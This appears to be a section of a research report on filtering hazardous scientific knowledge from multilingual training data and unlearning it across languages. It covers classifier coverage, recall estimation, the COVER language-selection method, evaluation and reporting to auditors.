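Apertus has the most fully described filter of this kind, although it targets toxic language rather than hazardous knowledge. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of nine languages: English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. XLM-R turns a document into numbers, and a small network converts these into a toxicity score. The team removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language. They released the classifiers, and the procedure needed little enough compute to run on trillions of tokens.

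That shows that a filter with a separate classifier for each language is practical. The details are less encouraging:

- There was no classifier for Russian, Arabic or Japanese. For languages outside the 20 with the most data, the team applied neither toxicity nor quality filters, because they had so little text to spare.
- The 5% cut-off is a quota. It removes the same share whether 1% or 10% of the documents in a language are toxic, and says nothing about recall.
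- Toxic examples were so scarce that the team counted any document with a score above zero on any of five types of toxicity as toxic.
- The filter skipped code, mathematics and the English collections selected for educational value, on the grounds that their selection had already filtered them.

The last exemption would be a serious mistake in a hazard filter. A clear explanation of a dangerous technique is likely to score well for educational value, and all the general English web text in Apertus's first training stage came from one of those educational collections.

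To cover more languages, a developer needs hazardous examples in each one, labelled by people who know both the language and the science. Translating the English examples is a start, but a classifier trained only on translations may miss documents that use different terms or describe techniques absent from the English set. A full-text index such as the one Altemir Mariñas and colleagues built could help specialists find original documents by searching for rare terms. The search lists also need work. One list of offensive words that team used had 592 terms for English and 21 for Italian, so a low count in Italian may only reflect the shorter list.

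People who can check the documents are harder to find than the documents themselves. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues offered authorship to volunteers who labelled at least 100 documents, and more than 80 took part, but for many languages they could find only one native speaker. The volunteers only had to recognise the language. Bronec and Helcl (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, plan to have people check about 1,000 translated unlearning examples per language, starting with Czech, Slovak, Norwegian and Greek, for which they can recruit colleagues. If judging a hazardous document takes ten minutes, 1,000 documents would take a specialist about 170 hours, and 1,000 in each of 20 languages would take more than 3,300 hours. Each specialist would also need permission to handle the material.

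### Measuring what the filter misses

A developer can estimate how much hazardous material remains by having experts read a random sample of the documents the filter passed. Suppose they read 300 unflagged Russian documents and find no hazards. If a fraction $p$ of the unflagged documents were hazardous, the chance of finding none would be $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate still consistent with the sample at 95% confidence:

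$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

So up to about 1% of the unflagged documents could be hazardous. In a collection of 10 million, that allows 100,000 misses.

The sample gives an even looser estimate of recall. If the filter had removed 2,000 hazardous Russian documents, its recall could be anywhere from 2% (2,000 out of 102,000) to 100%. To lower the limit from 100,000 misses to 1,000, the experts would have to read about 30,000 documents and find no hazardous ones. A developer who repeats the exercise for 100 combinations of language and format should expect up to five of the limits to be wrong by chance.

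Experts can find more of the filter's mistakes by reading the documents most likely to be hazardous. They might start with those just below the filter's threshold, or those it passed even though they contain a rare technical term. The developer then has to correct for the uneven sampling before estimating how many mistakes there are in total.

Comparing the results of two different screens can also show roughly how many documents both missed. Suppose the multilingual encoder finds 80 hazardous documents, translation finds 60, and 40 are on both lists. The encoder then caught two-thirds of what translation found. If it also caught two-thirds of all the hazardous documents, the total is 120. The screens found 100 between them, so about 20 remain. This estimate assumes that the two screens miss documents independently. A garbled table would probably defeat both, in which case more than 20 remain.

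Planting documents gives a more direct measurement. The developer has specialists rewrite known hazardous documents as Russian prose, tables, scripts and talks, then counts how many the filter catches. Fifty planted documents for each combination would easily show whether a filter catches nearly all the prose but only half the tables. The result applies only to documents like the planted ones, so it should supplement a random sample.

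### Choosing languages for unlearning

A developer may not need forget examples in every language, but the choice of languages matters. When Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu used gradient ascent on every layer with English examples alone, accuracy on school chemistry fell from 86% to 28% in English but was still 43% to 55% in the other languages. When they used Hindi examples alone, accuracy didn't change in any other language.

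Skow and colleagues therefore assume that the developer can supply forget examples in only $K$ languages and wants the forgetting to spread to the rest. Their method, COVER, picks the $K$ source languages before unlearning starts, using only harmless questions and their translations.

The first step is to measure how closely the model links two languages. Take a harmless English question, such as what Tarn green glaze is made of, and a set of Russian questions that includes its translation. For each layer, compare the model's hidden state at the end of the English question with its hidden state at the end of each Russian question, then average the similarities over the layers. The margin is

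$$\delta = \text{similarity to its own translation} - \text{similarity to the closest other question}$$

If the English question has a similarity of 0.90 to its translation and 0.82 to the closest other Russian question, the margin is 0.08. Subtracting the second number matters because the model represents two questions about glazes similarly whether or not they mean the same thing. COVER averages the margins over two sets of 100 questions to get $M_{s\to t}$, the link from source language $s$ to held-out language $t$.

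The next step scores each possible set of source languages $S$. Each held-out language counts only its strongest link to any of the sources, and the coverage of the set is the average over the held-out languages $T$:

$$F(S) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\ \max_{s\in S} M_{s\to t}$$

Suppose a developer can choose only two of English, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. English links well to Spanish (0.30) but weakly to Chinese (0.12) and Japanese (0.10), and Spanish links to both even more weakly. Choosing English and Spanish therefore gives a coverage of $(0.12+0.10)/2 = 0.11$. Japanese links to Chinese at 0.22, so choosing English and Japanese gives $(0.30+0.22)/2 = 0.26$. Spanish adds little once English is chosen, even though it may be a better source than Japanese on its own.

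The full version of COVER uses past unlearning runs to learn how much weight to give the average link, the weakest link and four similar measures. In most of the tests, it chose the same languages as the simple formula. The developer then runs unlearning as usual, with forget examples in the chosen languages.

#### How much it helped

Skow and colleagues tested choices of three languages on three small models, each of which had learned about TOFU's invented authors in six languages. They compared COVER with the average of all 20 possible choices. On two new forget sets, COVER cut mean residual access in the held-out languages by 7.8% to 27.3%.

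Those reductions are relative, and the held-out languages still kept between 27% and 45% of the access that unlearning was supposed to remove. The smallest gain was for Llama on one of the two forget sets, and that gain varied so much with the order of the training data that some runs probably gained nothing. Reusing the languages that had worked best for an earlier forget set did about three times as well in that case, but the two approaches did equally well on the other forget set.

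The gains were smaller on real text. With 100 news documents that people had translated into eight languages, residual access fell by 6.1% on Aya and 2.6% on Qwen when the prompt came from the start of a document, and by 2.0% and 0.9% when it came from the middle. A hazardous detail is more likely to be in the middle of a paper than in its first lines.

The researchers also let the models answer freely and had another model grade the answers. After unlearning with the languages COVER chose, about a quarter of each model's answers still disclosed the whole fact, compared with 27% to 29% for three arbitrary choices of languages. About half disclosed at least part of it. These averages include the three languages that had forget examples.

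COVER is an easy way to avoid a bad choice of languages. In one group of languages, the worst set of three left about twice as much residual access as the best. But the forget sets contained every fact the models were meant to lose, so COVER has not been tested on sources that a forget set misses.

#### Why not use every language

Unlearning in all six languages removes more, but it also weakens the model's recall of facts it should keep. The table gives averages over nine models. The last column is the drop in the probability of correct answers to questions about those facts.

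| Languages with forget examples | Target facts fully disclosed | Gibberish answers | Loss on retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% | 0.129 |
| Best three | 19.6% | 12.9% | 0.105 |
| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% | 0.130 |

Skow and colleagues don't explain the damage. A likely cause is that the forget examples contain far more than the secret. An answer such as "She was born in Baku" also contains grammar and common words, and unlearning makes all of it less probable. Unlearning in six languages does this to six vocabularies, which the model still needs to express the facts it should keep. That would explain the rise in gibberish.

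It doesn't fully explain the last column, where English alone did as much harm as all six languages together. The researchers also picked the best three after seeing the results, and with a limit on acceptable damage, so a developer couldn't count on doing as well. The safest conclusion is that unlearning in all six languages makes a model forget more but write worse. The effect on retained facts is less clear.

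Better methods may loosen this trade-off. LingTea outperformed the other methods that Hwang and colleagues tested, and by a wider margin in held-out languages than in trained ones. Changing only one shared layer may also help, though so far the evidence covers only school chemistry. When Skow and colleagues gave their three source languages unequal weights, full disclosure on Llama fell from 32% to 26%, but gibberish rose from 6% to 18%.

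### Testing the finished model

The final test should include languages and formats that were not used to train the filter, carry out the unlearning or choose the settings. Testers should ask each hazardous question in several forms: typed in English, typed in a held-out language, typed with a request to answer in another language, photographed, spoken aloud, and phrased as a request for code. They should also ask harmless questions in the same forms to check whether the model can still answer at all.

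That check is also needed before unlearning. Llama-3.2-3B scored 22.9% in Portuguese on a reading test with four choices per question, slightly worse than guessing. If it failed a hazardous question in Portuguese, the failure would not be evidence about whether the filter worked.

Someone also has to grade the answers in all these languages, and people should grade at least a sample in each, even if developers use a model for the rest. Skow and colleagues compared their automatic judge with a human on 192 facts. The judge was fairly accurate for complete disclosures, but it understated the share of answers that disclosed anything by about 11 percentage points. Partial disclosures matter for hazardous procedures because a user can collect the pieces.

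### Objections to wider coverage

Cost is the most obvious objection, but computing is the smaller part of it. Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about six. Running a 300-million-parameter encoder over the 3.6 trillion tokens of non-English web text in the Apertus index would take about 0.03% of the computation used to train the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model. Translating all of it with an 8-billion-parameter model means reading and writing about 3.6 trillion tokens each, which comes to

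$$\frac{2 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times (7.2\times10^{12})}{6 \times (70\times10^{9}) \times (15\times10^{12})} \approx 1.8\%.$$

The actual hardware time would be several times higher, because generating text uses hardware less efficiently than training does. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus, the same translation would take 16% of the training computation, before accounting for this inefficiency. Large developers can manage this, and small ones can use the encoder instead.

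Expert time is the main constraint, because the work needs people who know both the subject and the language, such as virologists who read Telugu, and more hardware can't replace them. It makes sense to spend that time first on languages with large technical literatures, such as Russian, Chinese, Japanese and German, and on formats that hold whole procedures. This leaves known gaps, but they are only some of the gaps in the present filters.

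A more troubling objection is that the work creates new hazardous text. Translating a forget set into 20 languages produces 20 sets of selected dangerous documents, and screening by translation turns an obscure Russian protocol into readable English. For screening, the developer can translate on a machine without outside access, keep the filter's score and delete the translation immediately. Labelled examples and forget sets have to be kept longer, so they need the same protection as the original hazardous material. Researchers could publish the classifier without them. Translating into three languages instead of 20 would also create less hazardous text. None of this removes the risk of a leak, and for the most dangerous documents an encoder that needs no translation may be the better choice even if it misses more.

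Filtering could also remove ordinary science from languages with little text. Suppose a language has 2,000 pages on virology, 20 of them hazardous, and the filter removes 90% of the hazardous pages and 30% of the others. It would remove 594 harmless pages to catch 18 hazardous ones, and speakers of that language would get a model less able to answer questions about vaccines and infections. Apertus's developers left such languages unfiltered because the languages had little text to lose.

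Small numbers also make manual review practical. Two reviewers could read those 612 flagged pages in a few weeks and put the harmless ones back, whereas English would have far too many to check by hand. Where no qualified reader is available, I expect most developers to leave the language unfiltered, which is defensible if they say so and test what the model can do in it.

### What a developer could tell an auditor

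A developer could truthfully say "We filtered hazardous content from our multilingual training data" about almost any filter described here, even one that had never caught a Russian document. The same is true of "our classifier supports 100 languages", which usually describes the text the encoder was trained on rather than the hazards the classifier can find.

A useful statement of coverage gives evidence for each combination of language and format. For Russian prose, a developer might report that the filter removed 2,000 documents that experts confirmed as hazardous, that it caught 44 of 50 planted ones, and that experts found no hazards in a random 300 of the 10 million documents it passed. The developer should add that the filter could still have missed about 100,000 hazardous documents. For Russian tables, the developer might only be able to say that the filter caught 19 of 50 planted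 documents and that nobody has sampled the documents it passed. For Telugu, the developer might have to say that it applied no filter.

An auditor of unlearning needs to know which languages and formats had forget examples, which ones the developer held out, and how often the model disclosed all or part of an answer in each. The developer should report the worst results beside the averages. The developer can compare the model with a retain-only oracle for planted facts but not for real hazardous knowledge, so it should report results for the two separately.

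The developer could also state what share of the training tokens falls into combinations with no measured recall. For a model like Apertus, trained on text in 1,811 languages, that share would probably be large even after a serious effort to measure recall. The auditor could use it to decide where to test first.
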